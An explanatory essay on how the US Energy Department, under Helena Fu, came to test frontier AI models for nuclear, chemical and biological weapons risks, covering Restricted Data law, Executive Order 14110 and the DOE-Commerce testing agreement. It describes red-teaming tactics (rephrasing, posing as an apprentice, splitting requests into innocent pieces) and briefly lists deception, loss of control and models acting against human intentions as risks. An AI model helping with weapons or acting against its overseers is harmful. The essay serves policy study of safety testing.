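# Helena Fu on the US Energy Department's role in testing frontier AI models for national security risks

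## Who Helena Fu is, and why the Energy Department was asked to test AI models

Helena Fu was the first director of the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET) at the US Department of Energy (DOE) and also the department's chief AI officer. From December 2023 she argued that DOE should help test the most capable AI models for dangers to national security, above all the danger that a model might help someone build a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. Besides its energy work, DOE looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and US law puts it in charge of the secrets of how they work.

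### DOE, its laboratories and NNSA

DOE traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Testimony of Helena Fu* (Fu, 2023), written for a House hearing held the day after her office opened, traced the department to the project's civilian successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both open and classified research. DOE still does both. Its 17 national laboratories work on subjects including fusion, genomes and the power grid. The government created one of them, Los Alamos, for the Manhattan Project, as E&E News' *DOE launches AI office* noted. Fu wrote that the laboratories employed over 70,000 people and that DOE had four of the world's ten fastest openly benchmarked supercomputers, which matters because large AI models need large computers.

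The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for the weapons. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* described it as DOE's semi-autonomous agency for maintaining the stockpile. NNSA also works against nuclear terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, so its staff have reason to know which technical advice would help someone build a bomb and which would be useless. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, made that case in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), calling the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for such evaluations. Smith was speaking for the agency, but it is hard to name another part of the US government with comparable expertise in nuclear weapons.

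### Restricted Data

A company that worries about biological weapons can hire biologists. Nuclear weapons are different, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret by statute.

On 1 August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a special category of classified information, Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a guide for officials who review documents, gives the category's scope as all data concerning:

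- the design, manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium);
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Restricted Data never expires automatically, and only DOE reviewers may declassify a document that contains it. Most other government secrets are classified under an executive order. They lose their protection automatically on a set date or event unless someone exempts them, and the agency that created them can release them. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2162, information leaves the Restricted Data category only after officials find that publishing it carries no "undue risk to the common defense and security". Outside the Defense Department, anyone who wants to read Restricted Data at the Secret or Top Secret level needs a DOE "Q" clearance, which requires a background investigation.

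The definition begins with "all data" and excludes only what officials have already declassified. According to the Wikipedia article *Restricted Data*, some readers of the Act conclude that atomic energy information is "born classified", even when nobody in government created it. If they are right, a chatbot that worked out a correct weapon detail from published physics would have produced a secret, and nobody could lawfully tell an uncleared engineer at the company that the detail was correct.

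So a company without the right clearances cannot lawfully hold the answers it would need to check its model. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report on a web research tool in ChatGPT, illustrates the problem. OpenAI tested the tool on two sets of nuclear and radiological questions, including 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, but used no classified information or Restricted Data. It concluded that the tool could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but warned that this conclusion was limited to what it had tested and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with DOE. OpenAI added that physical requirements also limit the risk, because even a person with perfect instructions needs fissile material and the facilities to enrich or reprocess it, which are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide.

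Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts that there is much to test. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. She was criticising a filter that the AI company Anthropic had built to catch dangerous nuclear conversations with its model, Claude. If Claude never saw nuclear secrets, she says, the filter is moot. This is a good objection to the fear that a model will recite a classified document, but it has less force against the fear that a model will save a novice years by selecting and combining public facts and correcting his mistakes. Whether any given model can do that is an empirical question that outsiders without the secret answers are badly placed to settle, and the test is worth running even if Khlaaf turns out to be right about the result.

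### What a test involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and the set of frontier models changes every few months. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same underlying model, were frontier models when Anthropic published their *System Card* in September 2026.

Red-teaming means testing a model by acting as an adversary. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October of that year, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Testers try to get harmful output from the model so that its developer can measure the weakness and fix it.

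Suppose that a baker has a secret cake recipe and worries that a chatbot could reconstruct it. A tester red-teams the chatbot by asking for the recipe outright, then rephrasing the request, then posing as an apprentice, then splitting the question into innocent-looking pieces. Eventually the chatbot produces a list of ingredients and an oven temperature, but only the baker can check whether they are right. If she marks each line right or wrong and publishes the marks, she gives away the recipe. She should therefore run the test in her own kitchen and share only what the chatbot's developer needs to know.

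In a classified evaluation, the questions, answers or results are secret, so only people with security clearance can run it or read it, and the public has to take much of the testing on trust. The model also has to run on a computer approved for classified information, because the conversation may contain some. DOE has such computers, and NNSA has described running frontier models on a classified system at Los Alamos for scientific work. A company can still learn from a secret test. Anthropic said in August 2025 that NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then given the company a list of warning signs of dangerous nuclear conversations. The list was written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive, so the company could use it to build a filter without learning the secrets behind it.

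The legal obstacle applies only to nuclear testing. Companies can do much of the chemical and biological testing without Restricted Data. Anthropic, for example, reported its own chemical and biological weapons tests of Mythos 5.1, and judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to synthesise a known weapon. DOE's case for a role in this testing therefore has to rest on its scientists and facilities, and other agencies and private laboratories have those too.

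### What Executive Order 14110 required of DOE

DOE's leaders wanted the job of testing AI models before the White House assigned it to them. In September 2023, Deputy Secretary David Turk said the department could play "an incredibly important role" by developing methods for assessing and red-teaming AI models, according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). The department held this position before Fu became its main spokesperson, and her December testimony contains almost the same sentence as Turk's.

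The order, signed the month after Turk spoke, gave DOE one testing task of its own and a supporting part in several others.

| Section | Task | DOE's part | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(b) | Tools for evaluating AI models, testbeds and guardrails | Leads | 270 days |
| 4.1(a) | Guidelines for red-teaming by developers, and testing environments | Coordinates with Commerce, which leads | 270 days |
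| 4.2(b) | Technical conditions that decide which models and computing clusters companies must report | Advises Commerce, which decides | None given |
| 4.4(a) | Assessment of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats | Advises Homeland Security, which leads | 180 days |
| 5.2(g) | An office to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies across DOE | Leads | 180 days |

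Section 4.1(b), the core provision, required the Secretary of Energy to develop a plan for DOE's AI evaluation tools and testbeds, and to carry it out as far as the law and available money allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether an AI system could produce output that posed a threat or hazard in any of six fields: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. They also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, meaning models somewhat more capable than those already on the market. DOE also had to develop guardrails to reduce the risks. It was to do all this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats", a relevant restriction for a department that maintains a nuclear arsenal.

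The section directed the secretary to consult private AI laboratories, academics, civil society and outside evaluators "as appropriate", but it gave DOE no power to make a company hand over a model. It also did not explain how secret tests, which outsiders cannot replicate without seeing the questions, would fit the order's definition of a testbed as a facility for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing".

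DOE had an advisory role on CBRN misuse. The order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate, in consultation with the Secretary of Energy, how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and to report to the president on which types of model posed the risk and how the government might oversee them. Homeland Security also had to consult experts, including DOE's, about model capabilities. The order put "a particular focus on biological weapons" in this work, so the White House was most worried about a different field from the one where DOE had its strongest legal position.

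The models to be tested were mainly what the order called "dual-use foundation models". These are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition's first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Models that met the definition still counted if their developers added safeguards. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, but its terms shaped everything Fu argued for in her first year.

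### Fu and her office

Fu had experience as a coordinator when she took the job. The Department of Energy's *Helena Fu* page lists a degree in urban studies and planning from MIT and a master's in environmental policy from Harvard. From 2012 to 2018 she worked at the US embassy in Beijing, first as deputy for clean energy and then as head of DOE's China office, where her responsibilities included nuclear security and nonproliferation. She then co-chaired a government subcommittee on research security at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and later ran DOE's office for international scientific cooperation. MeriTalk reported that she was later director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and then an adviser to DOE's under secretary for science and innovation.

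DOE opened CET on 12 December 2023 with Fu in charge. The order had called for such an office in a passage about climate resilience and clean energy, part of its section on promoting innovation. It had assigned the testing tools to the Secretary of Energy without mentioning the office. MeriTalk described Fu's job as chief AI officer as coordinating DOE's own use of AI, managing the risks of that use and promoting innovation. That title did not make Fu responsible for testing other people's models.

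CET covered biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors as well as AI, and it reported to the under secretary for science and innovation. That under secretary oversaw 13 of the 17 laboratories, according to *Office of Critical and Emerging Technology (OCET)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. On paper, CET's reach was wider. In a budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) gave it "primary responsibility for coordinating" across the department and the laboratories, and named NNSA among the bodies whose expertise it would draw on. By September 2024, the office listed model evaluation for CBRN and cyber threats in its slides summarizing DOE's work under the order, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024).

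The Future of Life Institute describes CET as the replacement for an AI office that DOE set up in 2019. In FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups*, a DOE spokesperson gave a slightly different account, saying that the department had dissolved the older office and was moving its work mainly to the Office of Science and the chief information officer. CET seems to have taken over the older office's coordinating role but little of its daily work.

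Fu described the new office in similar terms in a January 2024 interview for The Hill's *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department*. She said it would do no research itself and would concentrate on "setting a vision and coordinating across the department". She said she was not a technical expert in the technologies and called her field "systems thinking". She described DOE as an open, civilian agency with a national security mandate, a combination that left its people "very comfortable working on both sides of the line".

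She was equally clear that CET would not regulate. In *The US has a new plan for wielding AI*, a Semafor article from the day the office opened, McDonnell (2023) reported her view that DOE would look for vulnerabilities and possible abuses and pass them to other agencies. DOE's research would supply "the meat and bones of what could go into regulation". She also told The Hill that DOE was already working with Commerce, its standards institute and Homeland Security on model guardrails that might become part of eventual rules.

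Weapons testing was not yet prominent in these conversations. The early priorities McDonnell listed were AI for fusion power, more efficient supercomputers, wider access to DOE's data, and tests of AI models for weaknesses that hackers could exploit. This selection may reflect McDonnell's coverage of climate and energy. Fu said more about weapons the next day, when she testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

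## The case she put to the House in December 2023

The House Energy and Commerce Committee held subcommittee hearings on AI in the autumn of 2023. Its first full-committee hearing on AI was on 13 December, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *House Energy and Commerce Committee Holds First AI Hearing* (2023). Fu testified alongside Saif Khan of the Commerce Department and Micky Tripathi of the Department of Health and Human Services.

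Most of the eleven pages that Fu submitted describe what DOE does with AI: supercomputers, the power grid, abandoned oil wells, fusion. Her argument for testing other people's models is scattered among these. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems can pose security risks, including risks from biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber weapons.
2. Industry has led the development of AI but cannot manage these risks alone.
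3. The government therefore has to work with industry.
4. DOE has the scientists, computers and industry partnerships that the work needs.
5. So DOE should help develop ways to assess and red-team AI models.

The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is a reason to involve the government, but not necessarily the Energy Department, and officials from two other departments with a claim to the work were sitting at the same table.

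### Why companies cannot do it alone

Fu gave three reasons for step 2:

- Companies cannot know all the relevant threats, because much of that information sits with the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security establishment.
- Companies invest according to their markets and customers. The government can help them limit "externalities", an economist's word for harm that falls on people outside a transaction.
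- American companies now compete with states that have large resources and want to overtake them.

She concluded that the country needed an "unprecedented industry-government partnership". She did not ask Congress for a licensing system or the power to inspect models.

*Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (Turk, 2023) had given the Senate Energy Committee the same three reasons, almost word for word, on 7 September. Fu was presenting the department's case, so it would be a mistake to read the wording as her own thinking. Her few departures from Turk's text are more interesting, and two of them concern testing.

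### Why DOE in particular

Fu answered that DOE combines things that other agencies keep apart. It is "entrusted with one of the nation's most potent national-security assets", meaning the nuclear arsenal, and has its own intelligence branch, but it is also a civilian agency that works on clean energy. Its staff do open science with universities, proprietary research with companies and secret work with the defence and intelligence agencies. It also owned Frontier, then the world's fastest publicly benchmarked supercomputer.

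She did not explain why each of these matters for testing, but the reasons are easy to infer. People who know how weapons work can tell whether a model's answer is right. An intelligence branch can tell testers what real adversaries are trying to do. A developer has some reason to trust a department that is used to handling companies' trade secrets with an unreleased model. And people who do both classified and unclassified work can turn a classified finding into advice that uncleared engineers may read, as NNSA later did for Anthropic. That last ability is probably DOE's best qualification, because few agencies routinely both keep secrets and publish guidance in the same technical field.

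Fu supported the claim with history instead. She compared AI to the atomic bomb as a technological challenge that could change society. She said the Manhattan Project mobilised the country's scientists to win a race, and the Atomic Energy Commission then had to train people who could "understand and control the risks" of nuclear technology. She credited this legacy with a nuclear navy, a nuclear deterrent, cancer treatments, the first map of the human genome and a technology now used to make microchips. One difference, she said, was that "we are not starting from zero on AI", because Congress had spent billions of dollars on DOE's computers over the previous decade.

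She left a bigger difference out of the comparison. The government commissioned the bomb, owned it and decided who could learn how it worked, whereas private companies built the frontier models of 2023 and offered them to the public. DOE could test those models only if the companies cooperated, and if it found a problem it could do little more than report it. The Manhattan Project is a better precedent for spending public money on science quickly, and Fu mostly used it that way. The passage leads into supercomputers, and testing comes up only afterwards.

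### What she said was already happening

Fu told the committee that NNSA's laboratories were studying how AI could improve "an adversary's understanding of nuclear threat devices" (broadly, bombs that terrorists might improvise or steal). NNSA was also working with industry to analyse the outputs of AI models, and DOE was working with Commerce on guidance and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for AI capabilities that could cause harm.

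In September Turk had said that NNSA and industry were working to "develop safeguards". Fu made the much weaker claim that their work would "inform potential future development of mitigations". The difference may only reflect a cautious reviewer, but her version is the better guide to how far the work had got by December.

As an example of DOE's evaluation work, Turk had also written that the department was drawing on its knowledge of nuclear weapons to understand how AI could shorten the time a country needs to develop one. At the same point in her testimony, Fu instead described the joint work with Commerce, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as her examples of harmful capabilities. This was most likely because the executive order, which President Biden had signed between the two hearings, told the departments to work together. Still, it was odd that the paragraph in which Fu argued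 most directly for DOE as a tester used examples from two fields where DOE had no special legal position.

She added that DOE was "conducting AI red-teaming tests" at the time, but a page later she listed red-teaming among the things that DOE "will help conduct" under the order. Both statements can be true if a small effort was under way and a larger one was planned. She named no company, model, method or result, so members of Congress could not tell how many models DOE had tested. The red-teaming of Claude that Anthropic later described probably began after this hearing, in which case she was referring to other tests.

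MeriTalk reported that Dawn Zimmer, a senior official in DOE's information technology office, repeated the sentence about nuclear threat devices nearly verbatim in a later speech, again without saying what the laboratories had found.

### What members asked

Committee staff had not prepared members to press her on any of this. Their briefing memo, *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2023), covered energy mainly in terms of running the grid and protecting it from hackers. It discussed AI and biological weapons in the section on health care, and none of its six suggested questions was about testing models.

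The fullest press account is the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*, whose reporters filed it before the hearing ended. The committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said that parts of the executive order had started down the European Union's path of overregulation. Fu agreed that companies needed room to lead. She said DOE had to focus on using its scientific data to train models for its own missions, understanding how "black box" models work, and applying models in classified settings. Her point about black-box models was the closest she came to discussing testing, because when nobody can explain how a model reaches its answers, trying it out is the main way to learn what it will do. Members then asked about the grid, and Fu also talked about energy permits and predicting fusion ignition.

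Medical Economics' *HHS* (2023) listed other topics that members raised, including energy-efficient supercomputers, climate change and children hooked on apps. Akin's summary emphasized calls for a national privacy law. None of the three accounts mentions a question about testing companies' models. They are short and may have left one out, but most members had plainly come to talk about other things.

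Senators had shown more interest in September. Rev's transcript of the hearing where Turk testified, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, records the committee's chairman, Joe Manchin, asking what DOE and its laboratories could do about chatbots that might help someone start a pandemic. Turk and Rick Stevens, who ran computing and life sciences at DOE's Argonne National Laboratory, both answered. Fu made the same case as Turk, so the two men's answers are the best available test of it.

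### How far secrecy supports DOE

Manchin's question came from a classroom exercise at MIT in which students with no scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four viruses that might cause a pandemic, explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. Nobody in the classroom needed a security clearance to run the test or to see that the results were alarming.

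It is harder to say whether the advice would have worked. Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University, another witness, told Manchin that many steps lie between having a genetic sequence and causing harm on a large scale. A serious test would have to find out whether a model helps with those steps, which requires experienced biologists and perhaps a laboratory. DOE has both, and so do other agencies. Turk said that the Defense Department and Health and Human Services would have to be involved, and that other agencies "already have a lot of programs" in biodefence. He added that DOE's laboratories work for those agencies too. That is a good reason to use the laboratories, but they could do the work under another department's direction.

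Expertise in biology also exists outside the government. Two years later, one of the House committee's subcommittees took up AI and biology and heard from Jassi Pannu, a health security scholar at Johns Hopkins University (*Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, 2025).

Some biological information is secret, such as what the intelligence agencies know about foreign weapons programmes. Turk pointed out that DOE has an intelligence branch and need not rely on "what's in the open record". But other agencies also have access to intelligence, and a tester could do a lot of useful work without it. The same is largely true of chemical weapons, because much of the underlying chemistry is in journals and textbooks.

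The argument is much stronger for nuclear weapons, and Fu understated it. She wrote that companies cannot be fully aware of the *threats*, but officials could address that by briefing a few cleared executives. A briefing would not remove the main obstacle, which is Restricted Data. Someone with lawful access to the correct answers has to grade the model's responses, and in the United States that means turning to DOE. DOE and Commerce recognised this difference between nuclear and biological testing the following year, when they divided the two between them.

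### Harm that companies do not pay for

A company that spends three more months testing a model before releasing it bears all the losses from the delay. If it releases the model now and someone uses it to kill thousands of people, most of the harm falls on strangers. The company will therefore tend to test less than the public would want, even if everyone there is decent and worried. This is a sound reason for having someone other than the developer check the model.

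The externality argument does not establish who should act, and it fits poorly with what DOE was offering. Fu had said the day before that her office would not regulate, and her testimony was about helping industry. A company with poor incentives can decline that help. Voluntary testing works best on developers that already want to know what is wrong with their models, but the externality argument gives reason to worry about the others.

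Fu listed DOE's industry partnerships among its strengths, and they do help it get access to models, but they also raise a question about its independence. DOE buys computers from technology companies, develops hardware with them and wants to use advanced AI in its own weapons and energy work, so it has reasons to want the models to succeed. This doesn't show that its testers would be lenient, but DOE does need some separation between the people who promote AI and the people who test it, and Fu did not discuss one. Commerce has a similar difficulty, since promoting American business is part of its job. Even so, Brian Babin, a later Republican chairman of the House science committee, praised DOE's laboratories for their AI expertise in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing* and credited Commerce and its standards institute with "independent model evaluations that the private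 sector can trust".

### Computers and competition with China

Stevens told Manchin that more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China, too many for people to evaluate by hand. He said DOE would have to use other AI systems and its supercomputers to assess them.

He was right that manual testing does not scale. But very few of those thousand models were frontier models, and the rest were much less likely to help anyone build a weapon. Running a model through a set of questions also takes far less computing power than training it did, so the size of the Frontier supercomputer does not settle the matter. Computers on which testers may lawfully store the secret answers and have another AI system do the marking are scarce, so the hardware argument is strongest for tests that already need secrecy.

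Fu's remaining argument was about rivalry with China. She wrote that China had moved to copy the national laboratory system and was investing heavily in AI. Turk's version had put Chinese investment at nearly $27 billion by 2026, but Fu dropped the figure. Manchin had compared a similar number with US government spending of about $3.3 billion a year. The comparison is unfair if the Chinese total includes private money, because American companies were also spending a great deal.

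Even with better numbers, the argument would mainly support building AI systems rather than testing them. At the September hearing, Turk presented FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology), a proposal for DOE to develop its own large scientific AI systems. Stevens told senators that DOE was "the only agency that can do this", referring to advanced AI for science and national security. Neither the proposal nor Stevens's claim makes DOE the right body to test a chatbot. If anything, fear of falling behind is a reason to test less, because testing takes time.

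Rivalry with China does give the government a reason to examine Chinese models as well as American ones. DOE could contribute to that, but so can other agencies. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's body for testing advanced models, assessed the national security implications of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Obernolte, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, commended the center for the report and backed giving it the job of evaluating frontier models.

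## Who tests what: the 2024 agreement and her Senate testimony

In the summer of 2024, DOE and Commerce agreed in writing on who would test AI models for which dangers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* covers all of DOE, including NNSA. Commerce acts through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chiefly through the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up there to test advanced models. (Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.) The memorandum names Fu as DOE's "Principal Coordinator" and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, as Commerce's. They were to meet at least once a year and communicate regularly about red-teaming and national security.

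### How the work divides

Who does a test depends on the danger and on whether the test is secret:

| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, DOE also tests | DOE tests |
| Cyber, autonomy, loss of control | Commerce leads | Neither department named |

"Autonomy" here means a model's ability to act for long stretches without people, and "loss of control" means that people can no longer correct or stop it.

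The law on Restricted Data more or less requires DOE to run the classified nuclear tests. The case for DOE also leading the unclassified ones is practical rather than legal, since a tester who does not know the secrets could get a model to reveal one without recognising it.

The two departments overlap on chemical and biological testing. DOE "leads" on nuclear threats but only "performs" chemical and biological evaluations. Commerce leads only the unclassified work, so nobody formally leads the classified part. Yet DOE's announcement of the agreement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding to Advance Safe, Secure* (2024), listed classified chemical and biological evaluations among the "key focus areas" and did not mention nuclear ones.

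In *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero (2024) thought there was enough secret biology to justify that emphasis. They argued that a non-expert can hardly judge whether instructions for obtaining and spreading a biological weapon are accurate, because much of the relevant information is classified. They also warned that detailed test results could become "misuse roadmaps". Even a test that starts with public questions can therefore produce answers that nobody should publish. These are good reasons for some secrecy in biology, but not for choosing DOE in particular.

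The memorandum does not provide for classified cyber tests, but it leaves both departments free to work with other agencies. They have done so since November 2024 in a taskforce called TRAINS.

Commerce also leads negotiations with companies, on behalf of both departments, for access to their models. In return, DOE offers access to its supercomputers and, for people with the right clearances and a need to know, its classified cloud systems. DOE promises only its "best effort within existing processes" to meet Commerce's requests.

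### Following one model through

Imagine that a company called Alder has finished training a model and wants to release it in two months.

Kelly's institute asks Alder to let both departments test the model. Alder can refuse. If it agrees, Kelly, Fu and their departments' lawyers negotiate any terms needed to protect Alder's trade secrets.

DOE leads the nuclear test, most likely through NNSA. Its specialists might begin on an ordinary computer with questions that a good physics student could answer. They then move to a classified computer and ask the model to find the fault in a weapon design, where the right answer is Restricted Data. The classified computer is cut off from the internet and cannot reach Alder's servers, so Alder has to supply a copy of the model, which is probably the most valuable thing it owns. Alder's engineers cannot watch the test unless they have clearances.

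In the biological test, the institute leads the unclassified part. Its testers pose as a novice whose laboratory procedure keeps failing and see whether the model can fix it. Hanke and colleagues advised against checking dangerous designs in a real laboratory and suggested substitutes, such as testing whether a model can make a harmless germ spread more easily. DOE's biologists may run unclassified tests of their own. They also run the classified part, where they might compare the model's suggestions with what intelligence agencies know about a foreign weapons programme.

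If a model does nothing alarming in the unclassified tests but gives useful weapons advice in a classified one, DOE "reads in" Commerce staff who have clearances and a need to know, which means telling them the secret outcome. It does this "as necessary and appropriate", so it has a good deal of say in how much they hear. The institute's uncleared testers may never learn why their colleagues are worried.

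Someone then has to tell Alder something it can act on, but the memorandum does not assign that job to anyone or set a score above which either department should object to the release. Alder could still release the model on schedule. DOE could test it again afterwards, which is worth doing because users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards.

Hanke and colleagues recommended that DOE set its risk thresholds before testing and tie each one to a response, from screening customers to halting development. They were right to put thresholds first, because a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to argue that a bad result is tolerable. But DOE cannot impose a threshold on Alder. The company would have to accept it when granting access, and under the memorandum Commerce leads those discussions.

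### What the agreement does not do

The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations. It moves no money or staff between the departments, and each pays its own costs. All the work depends on funds being available. The memorandum lasts five years from signature, and either side can leave earlier with 30 days' notice.

The agreement can still be useful, since agencies often work well together under agreements that no court would enforce, provided that people on both sides want the work done. But the table above describes only intentions. If DOE had no money for biological tests in some year, or if Commerce negotiated access for itself without including DOE, neither would have broken any legal duty to the other.

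### What Fu told the Senate

Fu testified before the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee on 12 September 2024, with Shaun Gleason of DOE's Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures. The committee's transcript, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research, Application* (2025), is mostly about China, spies in the laboratories, quantum computing and the electricity needs of data centres, but Fu discussed testing in answers to two senators.

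John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how DOE worked with NIST and other agencies on AI safety. Fu replied that NNSA had taken up the issue before the executive order and had been "doing evaluations of open models and proprietary models for some time now". She hoped to bring that expertise to the AI Safety Institute.

This was more than she had told the House nine months earlier. She still named no model and gave no result, but she did mention open models. Anyone can download and run these, so NNSA could test one, even on a classified computer, without asking its developer. It needs Commerce's negotiators only for the proprietary models.

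In the same answer she said, "We are working on an MOU [memorandum of understanding] with the AI Safety Institute". This is hard to reconcile with the dates on the document. Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, dated her signature 22 July. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, signed on 22 August, three weeks before the hearing. The departments had intended to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing it, but DOE announced it on 30 October, as an agreement "signed earlier this year". There is no explanation for the discrepancy in the hearing transcript or the announcement.

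### The 10^26 threshold

John Hoeven of North Dakota asked how anyone measures who is ahead in AI. Fu began with the figure in the executive order, 10^26, which she described as the amount of "power" used to train some of the most powerful models. Hoeven objected that this was "just an input", and Fu agreed that it was "imperfect".

She meant computing power, not electricity. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. In the text that the Federal Register (2023) printed, the threshold is the total number of operations used to train a model from start to finish. The order had a separate threshold for the speed of a computing cluster, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach the training threshold in

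10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical speed, and at 40 per cent of it the job would take about 29 days. The electricity bill would depend on how efficient the chips were.

Passing the threshold required a developer to report to Commerce on its training plans, its security and the results of its own red-teaming, but it did not trigger a government test. The figure was a stopgap until Commerce came up with something better.

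The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, so its drafters already accepted that danger depends on what a model learns as well as on how much computation goes into it. Fu similarly suggested to Hoeven that one could also look at a model's training data. A count of operations can mislead. A badly trained model may exceed the threshold and be useless to a terrorist, while a later one may stay below it and be more capable, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computation.

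Still, a company can work out the total computation before training starts, while testing has to wait until the model exists. Computation is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing which models to look at first, though it is a poor measure of danger. Federal policy has since moved towards measuring capability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for classified benchmarks to identify the models that need attention, based on their cyber capabilities.

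Fu gave NNSA's red-teaming as an example of a better measure. She told Hoeven that NNSA was pairing data scientists with radiological and nuclear experts to understand "how capable some of these models are relative to each other". The pairing makes sense because data scientists know how to get the best answer out of a model but need a weapons expert to judge whether that answer would work. Weapons experts working alone may give up after a few clumsy prompts.

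A ranking can show that one model has more knowledge of bombs than another, but not whether either has enough to pose a security risk. To judge that, the testers need a fixed standard, such as what a competent person could achieve with a library and a search engine.

### FASST as a source of warning

Fu mainly wanted the Senate to support FASST, DOE's proposal to build its own large scientific AI systems. Its four parts were preparing DOE's scientific data for training, building new computers, developing safe and trustworthy models, and applying them. When DOE launched the initiative in May 2024, the president had requested $455 million for it. Kaushik called that a starting point in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* and said the job would arguably take tens of billions over five years. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Joe Manchin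 and Lisa Murkowski, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years.

In her written testimony, Fu tied this to testing, writing that FASST would support the AI Safety Institute by providing computing resources and "an independent ability to detect inflection points in model capabilities", meaning moments when models suddenly gain new abilities. She also argued that the government needs its own technical capabilities and cannot rely on outsiders for national security. This went further than her argument to the House, which was based on what companies could not do alone.

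She did not explain how building models would help anyone notice a jump. Department of Energy slides from the same month partly explain it, saying that developing frontier-scale models would give "insight into the properties of AI systems at scale" and help the department predict new behaviour. Presumably, a laboratory that trains a series of ever larger models could test each one to see at what size a new ability appears. It could then estimate what a company's next model will do without depending on the company's account. This would be one way to develop the forward-looking tests that the executive order had asked for.

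The first of two problems with it is that FASST was meant to build a different kind of model. During the hearing, Senator Angus King read out a poem about the committee that ChatGPT had written, which included a nonexistent senator from Texas. Fu used it to explain that commercial models learn from text on the internet, while FASST's would learn from scientific data of known origin. She had told Axios that FASST's models would not necessarily give travel recommendations. But public chatbots are the models most likely to help a novice build a weapon, and a jump in the abilities of a model trained on physics data may be little help in predicting when chatbots will make their next jump.

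The second problem is that $455 million would probably have left DOE some distance behind the companies, and a builder can see a new ability coming only if its models are at or near the frontier. DOE would have learned about most jumps in ability by testing the companies' models, which it could do without FASST. The case for building is stronger for specialised scientific models, such as those that design proteins, because DOE has unusual data and companies, as Fu pointed out, may have little reason to invest.

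### Can a builder be a neutral tester?

IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommended in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside testers have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. DOE has the expertise and many of the resources, and Commerce can negotiate the access. Independence is harder to ensure, because DOE's ties to technology companies already gave it reasons to go easy on its partners.

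FASST would have made this worse by having DOE build frontier-scale AI as well. A company whose models competed with DOE's might suspect its motives. Manchin and Murkowski's bill put a programme for evaluating AI risks inside the programme for building AI, and directed the same secretary to seek partnerships with private companies. Its list of risks also included malware, deception and models acting against human intentions, much of which the memorandum had left to Commerce. Fu's office was also involved in both testing and building AI. On 6 September, two weeks after Locascio signed the testing agreement that named Fu as coordinator, Fu signed a DOE notice requesting public comment on how to build FASST. One of its questions was what DOE should consider in its CBRN red-teaming.

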